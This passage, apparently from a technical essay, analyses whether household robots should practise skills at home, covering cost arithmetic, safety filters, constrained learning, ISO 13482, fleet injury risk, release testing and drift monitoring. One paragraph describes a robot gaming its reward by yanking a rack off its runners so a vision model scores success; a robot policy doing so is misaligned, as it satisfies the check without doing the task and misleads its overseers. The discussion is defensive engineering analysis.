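In 51 minutes of robot time, the arm made 79 valid attempts and people intervened 11 times, including to set up the cube at the start of sessions. The researchers compared two rules. Under the first, the robot kept trying whenever the cube was within reach. It succeeded 79% of the time, and failed attempts took 27% of the execution time. Under the second, it also asked for help after two failures in a row, and those figures were 66% and 36%. With only five sessions, the difference could easily be chance.

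Asking for help after repeated failures brought no benefit here. The robot placed the cube in eight of the 13 attempts made straight after a failed placement, about the same success rate as across all 47 attempts. A stiff rack could behave differently, because whatever made it catch may still be there at the next pull. Logs from ordinary use would show whether failures on that rack come in runs.

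The arm spent about a quarter of its total time returning to its starting position and checking results. This share was much larger in one RLT experiment. Physical Intelligence reports that two hours of training on plugging in a network cable produced only 15 minutes of robot data, with the rest spent on resets and other overhead. A robot reported to have learned a task "in 15 minutes" may therefore have occupied the kitchen for much longer.

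### When practice pays for itself

Suppose the family uses the dishwasher 250 times a year, and the robot's ordinary pull opens the stiff rack 80% of the time. Suppose also that the robot practises for 30 uses, succeeding in only half of them, and then opens the rack 95% of the time.

- During practice, the robot fails 15 times. Its ordinary pull would have failed six times, so practice costs nine extra failures.
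- Over the next 250 uses, the robot fails 12.5 times on average instead of 50, so practice saves 37.5 failures.

More generally, n practice trials with success rate q cost n × (p₀ − q) extra failures, where p₀ is the success rate before practice. If practice raises the rate to p₁, the next m uses have m × (p₁ − p₀) fewer failures. The family breaks even when

m = n × (p₀ − q)/(p₁ − p₀)

Here, practice takes 9/0.15 = 60 uses, or nearly three months, to make up for the nine extra failures it causes. If the manufacturer can send out a fix after one month, practice will have prevented only about three failures by then and caused nine. Practice might also fail to improve anything. Over a full year without a central fix, it needs at least a 24% chance of working to be worth the nine extra failures.

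The weakest assumption is that 30 trials are enough. Fifteen minutes of data on the cable task probably contained hundreds of attempts, since a typical one lasted between one and five seconds. With 300 trials instead of 30, practice on the rack would cause 90 extra failures, and the family would have to use the robot for this task 600 times, over almost two and a half years, before its improvement made up for them.

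The robot could avoid most of this disruption by practising on an empty rack between meals, when failed pulls wouldn't delay the dishes. But 300 attempts would take more than three hours at the pace of Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, and the family would have to rescue the robot about 20 times at FIND's rate.

Sharing what one robot learns prevents more failures when many homes have the same rack. If all 10,000 homes had it and every robot practised separately for 30 uses, the fleet would have 90,000 extra failures. If one robot learned the new pull and the manufacturer sent it to the others, the fleet would have nine. Even with only 50 such homes, as in the earlier example, separate practice would cause 450. The data from one successful practice session is worth collecting, but the manufacturer has to test the result on other racks before releasing it.

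### What can go wrong

**Fitting one home too closely.** Home practice is meant to produce some overfitting, since the adapter only has to work on this rack. Telrandhe and Sharma saw harmless overfitting when they trained their arm on demonstrations. As training continued, the policy became worse at predicting unseen demonstrations but better at the task, because the cube, tray and workspace were always the same. Overfitting becomes a problem when something changes. Their placement policy succeeded in all ten trials when people set up each start, but failed in all five when each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped. After the researchers made the arm return to its home position between attempts, it succeeded in 28 of 47. A repaired runner or a new floor mat could likewise make a practised pull fail, so the robot should repeat its test after any such change.

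**A robot can earn the reward without doing the task.** If it pulls a dishwasher rack so hard that the rack comes off its runners, a vision-language model might still record a success, because the photograph shows the rack outside the dishwasher. Training would then make the robot pull that way more often. Testing the model on 100 ordinary image pairs gives little protection, because a learning robot can drift towards the movements that the model misjudges. This apparently didn't happen on a large scale in FIND, where the success rate at the end of training was 70.4% according to the model and 71.9% according to human assessors in separate tests. The robot should still use a second check based on different evidence, such as whether the rack slides back in.

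**Losing other skills.** Freezing the VLA protects its weights, but an adapter can still make the robot perform worse. When Gong and colleagues added a single correction network to a frozen policy and trained it only to imitate the operator's interventions, average success fell from 39.2% to 6.7%. Their full method, which also learned from rewards and trained separate corrections for the base and the arms, reached 75.0%. For the rack, the simplest protection is to switch the adapter on only for the pull.

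**Wear and noise.** Under the simpler rule, Telrandhe and Sharma's arm turned its joints through a combined 7,690 degrees, or about 21 full turns, for each success. They had to refit part of its wrist after the first two sessions. The arm used hobby servos, and the researchers have not yet shown how joint travel relates to wear, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a commercial robot would last. The dishwasher also wears, and an already damaged rack may not survive 300 experimental pulls. The pulls would also be noisy, so the family would probably want the robot to practise while everyone is out, when nobody could rescue it.

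Limited computing power makes it harder for a robot to learn at home. RLT's small networks can learn on the robot, but the VLA beneath them also needs a computer to run on. Fang and colleagues used a workstation with a powerful graphics card, and every ENPIRE station had a newer one. Gong and colleagues ran the learning on a workstation separate from the robot. FIND's judging model runs on OpenAI's servers, so each attempt would send pictures of the kitchen outside the home. A battery-powered robot may have to train while it is charging, use a smaller model, or send data elsewhere. Sending data elsewhere would lose some of the benefit of learning on the device.

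### The best case for practising at home

Practice does the least harm where the robot already performs badly. Suppose the robot's usual pull opens the rack only 20% of the time, and experimental pulls do no worse. Practising then causes no extra failures, and if the robot reaches 80%, the family avoids 150 failures over the next 250 uses. But the robot still needs occasional successes to learn from, and Fang and colleagues assume the original policy already has some ability at every task. If the robot has never opened the rack, a person should demonstrate the movement first.

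Practice has its clearest advantage with **rare objects**. A hand-built cupboard or a discontinued dishwasher may exist in only one of the 10,000 homes, so the fleet's logs contain no useful examples and the manufacturer has little reason to buy one for its laboratory. The object still has to matter to the family, because learning to open a cupboard used twice a year is not worth 30 trials.

**Homes without a reliable connection** can't depend on the manufacturer to collect logs and send back updates, and some families may refuse to upload recordings. Their robots could still improve if the VLA, the learning software and the success check all ran locally. For the rack, the check could use the position of the hand instead of a vision-language model. Many current systems would not run all three locally. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models through an online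 service that can run a customer's policy on remote servers. A robot that relied on such a service could neither practise nor work normally offline.

**A sudden local failure** may justify practice even when a central fix is possible. If a runner bends on Monday and the robot can hardly open the rack on Tuesday, an hour of careful practice could have it opening the rack again that evening. Practice is most useful when no remote operator or technician is available soon, the movement needs only a small adjustment, and the robot can empty the rack first.

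## Limiting harm while a robot tries new actions

Emptying the rack before the robot practises protects the plates, but not a toddler who puts a hand between the rack and the door. Engineers can fence off a factory robot while it tries something new, but a home has no such fence. Some people in the home can't judge the danger, and others, such as a visiting neighbour, never agreed to a trial.

Household accidents also need very little force. A robot that tips a pan slowly can still scald someone, and splinters from a broken glass stay on the floor after the robot has stopped. The robot's arms can block its cameras' view of a cat, and a humanoid that loses its balance on the stairs can fall on whoever is below. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, built similar hazards into simulated homes, including fragile objects close together, a knife balanced on an edge, an active stovetop,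 and obstacles that the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see.

### Hardware limits and forbidden places

The first safeguard is the robot's body, because a light, padded arm with joints that give way can't hit anyone very hard. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², where m is its effective mass and v its speed. With an effective mass of 3 kg, that is 1.5 joules at one metre per second and 0.375 joules at half the speed. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that 1X's NEO has hands with tactile sensing and force control. If the motors physically can't exceed a force limit, a training error can't make the robot push harder than that.

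A force limit gives little protection against knives, hot water or broken glass. It can also make a chore impossible. If every way of opening the stiff rack takes more force than is safe for a child's fingers, the robot should leave that rack to the family.

Engineers can also limit how far an experiment departs from the robot's usual movement. Gong and colleagues capped the size of the corrections their robot could add to its frozen policy. This prevents large deviations, but a few extra centimetres may still lift a rack off its runners.

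The manufacturer can also bar experiments near stairs and hobs, with knives, glass or hot liquids, and whenever a person or pet is in the room. These rules work only if the robot recognises what they cover. Suppose a cat is in the kitchen at the start of 10% of practice sessions, and the robot overlooks it in 1% of those cases. With one session a day in each of the 10,000 homes, ten sessions a day would begin with an unnoticed cat. The rules also don't cover hazards that nobody listed, such as a hot baking tray left on the open dishwasher door.

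### Overriding unsafe commands

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It checks every command and replaces the dangerous ones. One common design, the control barrier function, uses a number h that is positive while the robot is safe, such as the distance from its hand to a forbidden zone. The filter lets a command through only if

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

With α = 0.1, a hand 20 cm from the hob may move at most 2 cm closer in the next time step, and a hand 5 cm away may move at most 0.5 cm closer. The hand therefore never reaches the hob. This guarantee holds only if the robot has located the hob correctly, the arm moves as commanded and a safe command exists. When a child runs towards the robot, there may be no safe command, because h shrinks even if the robot stands still.

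*VLSA* (2025) argues for such a layer on the grounds that, with safety training alone, the robot's behaviour depends on a network's probabilistic outputs and nothing enforces a boundary while the robot is working.

Many household hazards don't have a simple formula. Nobody can write down exactly when a robot will lose its grip on a bottle. Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMimic*, used simulation to train a set of networks, each of which estimates the probability that an action will lead to one type of failure. A real wheeled robot then watched a video of a person doing a chore and looked for its own way to do it:

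1. It sampled movements close to the person's and estimated the risk of each.
2. It carried out a movement with low estimated risk.
3. If all the options were too risky, it reversed its last movement and tried another route.
4. If about 50 such steps brought no solution, it went back and tried a different grasp.

The robot attempted seven household tasks five times each, including putting food in an oven and an item in a refrigerator. A human observer judged 14.2% of its actions unsafe when it explored without the risk estimates and 0.6% when it used them. It completed at least 40% of its attempts at every task, while a robot that copied the person's movements directly never completed one. This is good evidence that risk estimates learned in simulation can make exploration with real household objects much safer.

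But a 0.6% rate of unsafe actions is still high for a home. If a chore takes 50 actions and each has an independent 0.6% chance of being unsafe, about 26% of chores will include at least one unsafe action. The networks covered only six types of failure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Reversing a movement also can't repair a glass that the robot has dropped. The networks blocked some harmless movements too, so the robot succeeded less often at certain steps.

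The robot's response to a detected danger also matters. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a wrapper that returns a robot controlled by a frozen VLA to an earlier position when the risk rises. In simulation, the wrapper reduced the share of one VLA's runs with hazards involving the robot's body from 22.9% to 5.7%, with similar task success. In a comparison of several methods, hazards involving objects occurred in 10.7% of runs with a system that stopped when it predicted a failure, and in 6.8% with the wrapper.

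Stopping can itself be dangerous if the robot is holding a full pan or needs power to stay upright. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026) reports that ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is developing a standard for robots that can fall over when they lose power. The standard is due around May 2028 and covers industrial robots, so it won't settle how home robots should stop safely.

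### Training under a cost limit

A filter corrects commands after the policy has produced them. Constrained learning instead trains the policy to avoid unsafe behaviour:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Here the cost is the number of unsafe events, and d is the highest average number that engineers will accept. According to *VLA-Stem* (2026), researchers have used reinforcement learning for VLAs, including π*0.6, mainly to complete tasks, without making safety a central objective.

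Zhang and colleagues enforce the limit by training to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is an adjustable weight. Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. They compared this method with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning only to improve task success.

| Simulated task | Success, FLaRe | Success, with cost limit | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, with cost limit |
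|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.356 | 1.854 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.076 | 0.372 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.364 | 8.084 |

The combined safety cost of the three tasks fell by 83.58%, and success improved slightly. A fixed penalty for unsafe events did worse, with success at fetching falling to 45%. Success rates are also a poor measure of safety. FLaRe picked up the object in 91% of runs while averaging about seven units of safety cost.

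Zhang and colleagues limited safety violations to 20% of FLaRe's level, or about 2.3 per run for finding an object. A policy could therefore stay within the limit and still break safety rules about twice per run. Each violation counted as 1, so bumping into a wall in a narrow corner had the same weight as touching an active stovetop.

Weighting serious accidents more heavily doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a chipped glass counts as 1, a scald counts as 1,000 and the limit is an average of 0.01 per load. A policy that chips a glass once in 100 loads meets the limit, and so does one that scalds someone once in 100,000 loads. With 10,000 loads a day across the fleet, the second policy would scald someone about every ten days. Separate limits for each kind of harm are better, because engineers can set a much stricter one for scalds. But each would still limit only the average, so individual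 serious accidents could still happen.

The robot may also meet the limit only after training ends. Suppose unsafe events fall steadily from 0.05 per attempt to a limit of 0.01 over 10,000 training attempts. The robot will have caused 300 unsafe events by then, compared with 100 if it had stayed at the limit throughout. Zhang and colleagues trained their policies for 15 to 25 million steps in simulation, where nobody could get hurt. Their only test on a real robot was a demonstration of one pick-up task.

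Even after training, a robot can exceed the limit in unfamiliar surroundings. When the researchers changed the colours in their simulated homes, the average cost of finding an object rose from 1.854 to 3.095, above the limit. Leaving the special hazards out of the training homes also raised the average cost, to 5.01. A manufacturer therefore has to include realistic household hazards in training and then test the policy in homes that look different from the training homes.

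Later methods reduce safety cost further. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a network that estimates whether the robot can still avoid danger from its current situation. Training optimizes the policy for reward unless the robot is close to danger, in which case it optimizes for recovery. Across five benchmarks, the method reduced safety cost by 57% on average, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a policy on safety costs predicted by a video world model, so the robot doesn't have to physically make the risky attempts. Both methods rely on learned predictions, which are least reliable in situations that the training data did not cover.

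Constrained learning is therefore most useful before a home robot is released. The manufacturer can use it to make the shared policy more cautious, but shouldn't rely on it to protect a family while the robot is still learning.

### Asking permission and limiting the number of trials

The owner often knows things the robot doesn't, such as whether guests are about to arrive. A useful request for permission to practice would name the object, the duration and the precautions, for example 20 minutes on the empty lower rack, with children and pets out of the kitchen. The owner can then clear the room or refuse. Permission doesn't make the robot's movement safer, though, and the owner can't estimate the risk of an accident. Owners who get 20 requests a day will soon approve them without reading. They also can't consent on behalf of a guest, so experiments should stop when a visitor comes in.

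A cap on trials limits the total risk and stops the robot from repeating a hopeless attempt forever. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm twice hovered one or two centimetres above the cube without grasping it during its first unattended session, and its software would have kept trying indefinitely. Repeating a failed action on a jammed rack could break something. When the researchers later limited consecutive failures, most of the extra human time came from cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, so practice should also stop when an object falls or ends up somewhere unexpected. A cap does not limit how serious an accident is, and the worst one could happen on the first trial.

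### Injuries across the whole fleet

A risk that seems negligible in one home can be large across a fleet. Suppose all 10,000 robots make 20 exploratory attempts a day, and one attempt in a million injures someone:

10,000 × 20 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.2 injuries a day

At an injury rate of one in a million, the fleet would cause about 73 injuries a year, although a single home would average one every 137 years. The fleet would cause about 730 a year at a rate of one in 100,000 and about seven at one in 10 million.

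The manufacturer would have difficulty establishing which rate is right. A pilot in 100 homes would produce about one injury in 500 days, so a year without an injury would prove little. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about 3 million attempts without an injury. At 480 attempts a day in a test kitchen, one robot would need 17 years and 100 robots would need two months. Test kitchens would have no toddlers, so the result wouldn't cover some of the worst accidents.

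Reducing the number of attempts is much easier. If robots practise only in the 50 homes with stiff racks, with a cap of 30 attempts per home, the fleet makes at most 1,500 exploratory attempts. At one injury per million attempts, the expected number of injuries is at most 0.0015. The case against exploration is therefore much stronger for robots that experiment every day than for a few that practise one movement and then stop.

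### When a shared update is at fault

Central retraining avoids experiments in customers' homes, but a mistake in a shared update reaches every home that installs it. Suppose a faulty update adds one accident per 10,000 uses, and each robot does 20 chores a day:

10,000 × 20 × 1/10,000 = 20 accidents a day

If one robot had learned the same fault on its own, its home would expect an accident every 500 days.

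Both calculations involve 200,000 events a day, so the difference between the 20 accidents a day from updates and the 0.2 injuries a day calculated earlier for exploration comes entirely from the assumed accident rates. It doesn't show that updates are 100 times as dangerous. A fairer comparison gives both approaches the same chance of producing the same fault, for example 1% for each robot that learns separately and 1% for a shared update.

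| | Each robot learns separately | One shared update |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with the fault | Usually 80 to 120 | None with 99% probability; all 10,000 with 1% probability |
| Accidents a day | About 0.2 | Usually none; 20 if the update is faulty |
| Expected accidents a day | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The expected harm is the same, but it is distributed very differently. When robots learn separately, their failures are independent, and a few robots are nearly always failing somewhere. A shared update can cause a common-cause failure, where a single fault affects many robots at once.

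A common-cause failure is easier to notice. After twenty similar accidents in a day, the manufacturer would quickly suspect the new update and could withdraw it. If finding and withdrawing it took three days, the fault would cause 60 accidents. With a 1% chance of a fault in each of 12 monthly updates, the expected total would be about seven accidents a year. The independent faults would cause about 73 if nobody found them, and they would be harder to find because each affected home would have an accident only once every 500 days. Central updates are safer in this example only because the manufacturer detects and reverses mistakes quickly. Releasing an update to a few homes first would reduce the harm further.

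Robots that learn separately aren't fully independent either, because they start from the same policy and use the same learning software and success check. If that check counts a rack that has come off its runners as open, thousands of robots could learn to pull too hard. On-device exploration can therefore lead to a common-cause failure without any shared update, and the manufacturer would have no single new version to withdraw.

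A single cause can also make several protections fail at once. Suppose a robot has a person detector and a safety filter, and each misses a child once in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, both miss the child once in a million encounters. But if 5% of each protection's failures come from a shared cause, such as steam on the one camera they both use, both fail about once in 20,000 encounters, or about 50 times as often. A force limit in the motors or a different kind of sensor is more useful than another filter that uses the same camera.

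### What ISO 13482 covers

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is the international safety standard for service robots. ISO's page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase, but the testing company Intertek refers to "the updated EN ISO 13482:2026" in its notice for a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. This suggests that a European version is already out or about to appear. A manufacturer should confirm which edition applies before designing to either.

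The 2024 draft of ISO's second edition has a clause on "autonomous decisions and actions", with parts on safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification and validation. None of the clause's headings mentions learning or behaviour that changes after sale. The foreword lists cybersecurity, data protection and travel in lifts among the main additions since 2014, but not learning. Headings are only a rough guide to what a clause requires, but a manufacturer that wants its robots to learn at home should expect to justify this through its own risk assessment rather than a ready-made procedure.

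ISO also limits the draft's scope "primarily to human safety", so a robot could meet the standard and still break a family's glasses or ruin their dishwasher. Even on human safety, ISO cautions in a footnote that some of the numerical data the draft refers to may not suit elderly people and children.

The draft is more directly useful for the fixed protections because it has clauses on stopping, speed, force and where a robot may operate. If the manufacturer builds these functions separately from the policy, changing the policy's weights can't switch them off. Engineers can then validate the limits before sale, which is more practical than validating 10,000 future adapters.

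Manufacturers have less research to draw on for standards than for hardware. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered standards or cybersecurity. He also found that key safety standards had not kept pace with the technology.

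## Testing, releasing and tracing changes in behaviour

Suppose one of the 10,000 robots pulls a lower rack off its runners and breaks six plates. The manufacturer needs to know whether the same thing could happen in the other 9,999 homes. A robot's behaviour is auditable if someone can answer three questions about such an event afterwards:

1. Which policy was running?
2. Why did it act as it did?
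3. Who approved it?

### One shared version or 10,000 different ones

If the fleet runs one shared policy, engineers investigating an accident can use the version number in the robot's log to find the manufacturer's copy of the weights. To rerun the policy and get the same command, they also need the log to include the camera images, the instruction, the contents of the household memory, the version of the safety filter and the random noise from which the policy generated the movement.

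Engineers can't tell why a robot made a movement by inspecting its network's weights, so they have to experiment on the recording. They might delete the line "the lower rack sticks" from the household memory and run the policy again. If the policy now produces a gentler pull, that line contributed to the accident. Because every robot has the same weights, the result also helps engineers judge the risk in every other home.

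If each robot changed its own policy once a day, the fleet would produce 3.65 million versions a year, compared with 12 under monthly releases. Storage would be manageable, since a year's versions would fill 73 terabytes if each were a 20-megabyte adapter (a hypothetical size). But an investigation would explain only one robot's behaviour on one day, and engineers would have to examine other robots to find out whether they had learned the same pull.

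| | Monthly shared release | Fleet online loop, updated hourly | Every robot learns daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions a year | 12 | 8,760 | 3.65 million |
| Which policy was running? | The version number settles it | The log must show which version that robot had at that moment | Only that robot's own log can settle it |
| Why did it act as it did? | One investigation serves the whole fleet | The fleet may have moved on before anyone investigates | One investigation serves one home |
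| Who approved it? | A named reviewer | Whoever approved the learning procedure | Whoever approved the procedure and its limits |

A fleet's policy is only approximately shared while the robots learn online. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots doing the same task could run different versions of it during learning.

### From a trained policy to the whole fleet

The cheapest and safest tests should come first, so that engineers reject most bad versions before a robot runs them.

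1. **Replay on logs.** Engineers feed the new policy the recorded inputs from past loads and compare its commands with the old policy's. No robot moves.
2. **Simulation or a world model.** The policy acts in simulated kitchens, where each movement changes what it sees next.
3. **Hardware trials.** Robots in test homes run the old and new policies in random order, and the people who score the loads don't know which is which.
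4. **Staged release.** The manufacturer sends the policy to a few customers' homes, then to more.
5. **Monitoring.** Engineers compare homes that have the new policy with homes that still have the old one.
6. **Rollback.** If something goes wrong, the robots return to the previous version, which each of them has kept.

Replay can reveal commands that exceed a force limit or conflict with a stored preference. It can't show whether a new movement would succeed, because the log contains only the result of the old one. Its main use is to help engineers find the cases worth examining. If the two policies differ noticeably in 100 of 10,000 recorded loads, an engineer can watch those 100 and decide what to test on a real rack.

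Rollback also needs testing in advance. The old policy must be able to read anything stored in the household memory since the update, and the robot should switch versions between chores, not while it is holding a glass.

### How well simulated tests predict real ones

Researchers check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on real robots, then comparing the scores. They usually report the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. *SimFoundry* (2026) also uses the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how badly a simulator misorders policies. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real-world score between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order with it. It then averages these gaps over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

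Recent comparisons of simulated and real performance look promising. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports r = 0.91 between simulated and real success rates for four kinds of policy on three tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, in a learned world model. The scores correlated strongly with real ones on all four tasks, which included grasping a mug and sweeping up a pile. *PolaRiS* (2025) also reports a strong correlation, in scenes that the policies had not seen in training.

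Such results often rest on few real-world measurements. *PolaRiS* used 20 real trials per policy in each environment, and a policy that succeeds in 19 of 20 could have a true success rate from 76% to 99%. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares simulation with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, because matching real scenes to simulated ones is difficult. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both.

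A release gate also has a harder job than these studies. They compare policies that differ widely, while a manufacturer compares this month's version with last month's. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates. A hypothetical example shows how a high correlation can hide the error that matters:

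| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 95% | 90% |
| New version | 93% | 92% |
| Old prototype | 60% | 55% |

Here a manufacturer that relied on the simulator would release the worse policy, even though the correlation r is 0.995 and the mean maximum rank violation is only 0.013. The correlation is that high almost entirely because of the prototype.

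Simulators are even less accurate at predicting how often a robot does something unsafe. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies in matching simulated and real scenes, with 30 attempts for each of the 12 combinations of policy and setting. In all four settings, the policies ranked in the same overall order in simulation and reality. But the simulated and real rates of safety violations were almost uncorrelated (0.09), and the simulator's order held in only two of six comparisons. The kind of failure did carry over, as when one policy opened a drawer only after knocking over an object, both in simulation and on the real arm.

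Simulation is therefore good for rejecting much worse versions and for discovering new kinds of accident. A manufacturer shouldn't use it to approve a version that is two points better, or to estimate how many plates the fleet will break.

### How many real trials a comparison needs

Suppose the current policy loads the dishwasher properly 95% of the time, and the manufacturer wants to know if a new one has fallen to 93%. Engineers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want at least an 80% chance of noticing one that does (the power). The number of trials needed for each version is then about

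n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. For 95% and 93%, n is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651)/0.0004, or about 2,200.

| Fall to detect | Trials per version | Time in 100 homes, one load a day each | Time in one home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 140 | 1.4 days | 4.6 months |
| 95% to 90% | 430 | 4.3 days | 14 months |
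| 95% to 93% | 2,200 | 22 days | 6 years |
| 95% to 94% | 8,200 | 82 days | 22 years |

Robot studies rarely test on this scale. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used 120 trials per policy, which would reliably detect a drop from a 95% success rate only if the new rate was about 84% or lower.

The gate should approve a policy only if the test rules out a fall in success rate of more than, say, two percentage points. Finding no significant fall is not enough, because a small test can miss a real one. If each version succeeds in 95% of 2,200 trials, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 1.3 points either way, which is narrow enough.

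Testing for serious accidents takes far more trials because they are rare. If the accident rate is r per chore, the probability of seeing none in n chores is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. So it takes about 3 million chores without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

- A fleet of 10,000 robots that each do 20 chores a day needs 15 days.
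- One robot needs about 411 years.

The strongest statistical argument for a shared version is that a robot that keeps changing its own policy can never collect enough evidence to show that any one version is safe, even if all its versions are.

But the 15 days can't serve as a test before release, since the trials take place in customers' homes. If the true rate were one accident in 100,000 chores, about 30 people would be hurt in that time. Even a safe policy, with a true rate of one accident in 2 million chores, has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million chores without an accident. After one accident, the manufacturer would need about 4.7 million chores in total to support the same claim.

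### Why the release should start small

Take again the hypothetical faulty update that adds one accident per 10,000 chores.

| Homes with the update | Extra accidents a day | Average wait for the first | Extra accidents during a three-day investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 5 days | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 12 hours | 6 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 72 minutes | 60 |

Releasing an update to 100 homes first prevents most of the accidents that would otherwise happen while the manufacturer is still working out the cause, though not the first one. It also delays the wider release, because the update has to stay in those homes for 15 days to have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. Some of those homes should have stiff racks.

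Engineers can learn faster from warning signs that are more common than accidents, such as how often the safety filter overrides the policy. If overrides occur in 1% of chores under the old version and 2% under the new one, about 2,300 chores per version are enough to detect the difference. Robots in a hundred homes do that many in little more than a day.

### When central review exists only on paper

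All of this assumes that each version stays in use long enough to test. In the fleet online loop that Wang and colleagues ran, the learner periodically sent the robots an updated policy, and the practice typically took only a few hours. Even if a loop updated 10,000 home robots only once an hour, it would replace each version before it could be tested adequately. In that hour the robots would load about 417 dishwashers, enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 95% to 90% but not from 95% to 93%. They would do about 8,300 chores of all kinds, so even if there were no accidents, that would show only that the version's accident rate was below one in 2,800.

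The manufacturer could pool the results of successive versions, but only by assuming that the updates had not changed the accident rate, which is what the test was meant to establish. Central training therefore doesn't guarantee central review. A company that wants the speed of online training can run it on its own test robots and put one snapshot a month through release checks.

Slow releases can also get a superficial review, because the release gate catches only the failures its tests cover. If no test includes a hot baking tray on the open dishwasher door, a policy that drags the tray onto the floor will pass. Engineers who tune each version until it does well in the same three test kitchens will also unintentionally make the gate easier to pass, so some of the kitchens should be new each time.

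A long list of tests can block good policies. If a policy must pass 20 independent tests before release, and each has a 5% chance of failing a good policy, a good policy will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Reviewers will then get used to overruling failures. It's better to name a few tests in advance that nobody may overrule.

A manufacturer can measure how well its review works by planting faults. Engineers might prepare 20 policies with known defects, such as pulling too hard or ignoring the household memory, and send them through the gate without telling the reviewers. If the gate stops 18, its true detection rate for faults of this kind is probably between 70% and 97%. The result is only weak evidence about faults that nobody thought to plant, but a gate that misses half of the planted ones is clearly inadequate.

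### Making on-device learning easier to audit

Supporters of on-device learning can reply that a robot doesn't have to change without limits or leave no record. Four measures would help.

**Bounded adapters** limit how far learned behaviour can depart from the shared policy. Suppose an adapter may move the robot's hand at most 2 cm from its usual path, and only while the robot is pulling the lower rack. Before sale, engineers can run the shared policy with deliberate 2 cm errors in many directions and see what goes wrong. This gives them evidence about the whole range of movement adapters are allowed, without testing each adapter.

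**Signed version logs** record every change. For each new adapter, the robot stores the date, the trials it learned from, the test results and a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the weights). Each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, and a security chip signs the result with a secret key. Altering an old entry breaks this chain of hashes. Engineers can reliably tell from the log which policy was running, but to find out why it acted as it did, they also need the weights and the recorded inputs.

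**Automatic tests on the robot** can check a new adapter before it goes into use, but they are necessarily small. If 20 out of 20 pulls succeed, a success rate below about 84% is ruled out, but the true rate could still be 90%. The robot can also do a replay test, which carries no physical risk. It runs the adapter on stored recordings of other chores and checks that the commands stay exactly the same.

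Switching off the adapter returns the robot to its factory weights and undoes its on-device learning. The robot can do this itself after two failed pulls in a row, and the owner should be able to do it at any time. This is quicker than withdrawing a faulty release from 10,000 homes.

These measures are convincing for one narrow skill. Their main weakness is that when the manufacturer updates the shared policy, an adapter trained on the old version may not suit the new one. With 10,000 adapters, each release creates 10,000 combinations that no engineer has tested. Every robot would have to repeat its tests after the update and switch off its adapter if the adapter failed.

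Fleet statistics don't fully solve this problem either, because a few bad home-trained adapters barely change the average success rate that the manufacturer measures. If 1% of adapters reduce success from 95% to 50%, the fleet's average falls by only 0.45 percentage points. The approval therefore covers a learning procedure that usually works, but not how the robot behaves in a particular kitchen.

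### Detecting drift

A robot's behaviour can drift because learning changes its weights. It can also drift under a fixed policy as the camera lens gets dirty, a joint wears or the household memory fills up with old instructions. Engineers need to identify the cause because the remedy depends on it.

The simplest check is to run the robot's current policy once a week on a fixed set of recorded scenes, with the same random noise each time, and compare its commands with those from the day of release. If the policy is fixed, the commands should match apart from tiny rounding differences. If they don't, the weights or software have changed. If they match but the robot's work has got worse, the cause is in its body, its surroundings or its memory. A standard physical task, such as opening the empty upper rack while measuring the force, can then help find a worn joint.

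Engineers also need to watch results, and one established method is the cumulative sum, which keeps a running score. Suppose a robot normally fails at 5% of loads and the manufacturer wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each failure adds 13 points and each success subtracts one, but the score never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when it reaches 60. Successes gradually cancel out occasional failures, but several failures close together trigger the alarm.

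With these settings, an alarm comes roughly 125 loads after the failure rate doubles, or about four months in one home. A robot that hasn't changed gives a false alarm about once in 1,800 loads, or every five years, but 10,000 such robots would produce five or six false alarms a day. Someone has to check each alarm, or the robot that raised it has to check itself by running the recorded scenes.

If the robots share a policy, the manufacturer can also keep one score for the whole fleet and raise the limit to 150 points. It would detect a doubled failure rate within about 350 loads, which takes less than an hour on average, and would get a false alarm roughly every three weeks. This works only if the change affects most homes. A problem limited to the 50 homes with stiff racks would barely change the fleet's score, so the manufacturer needs a separate score for those homes.

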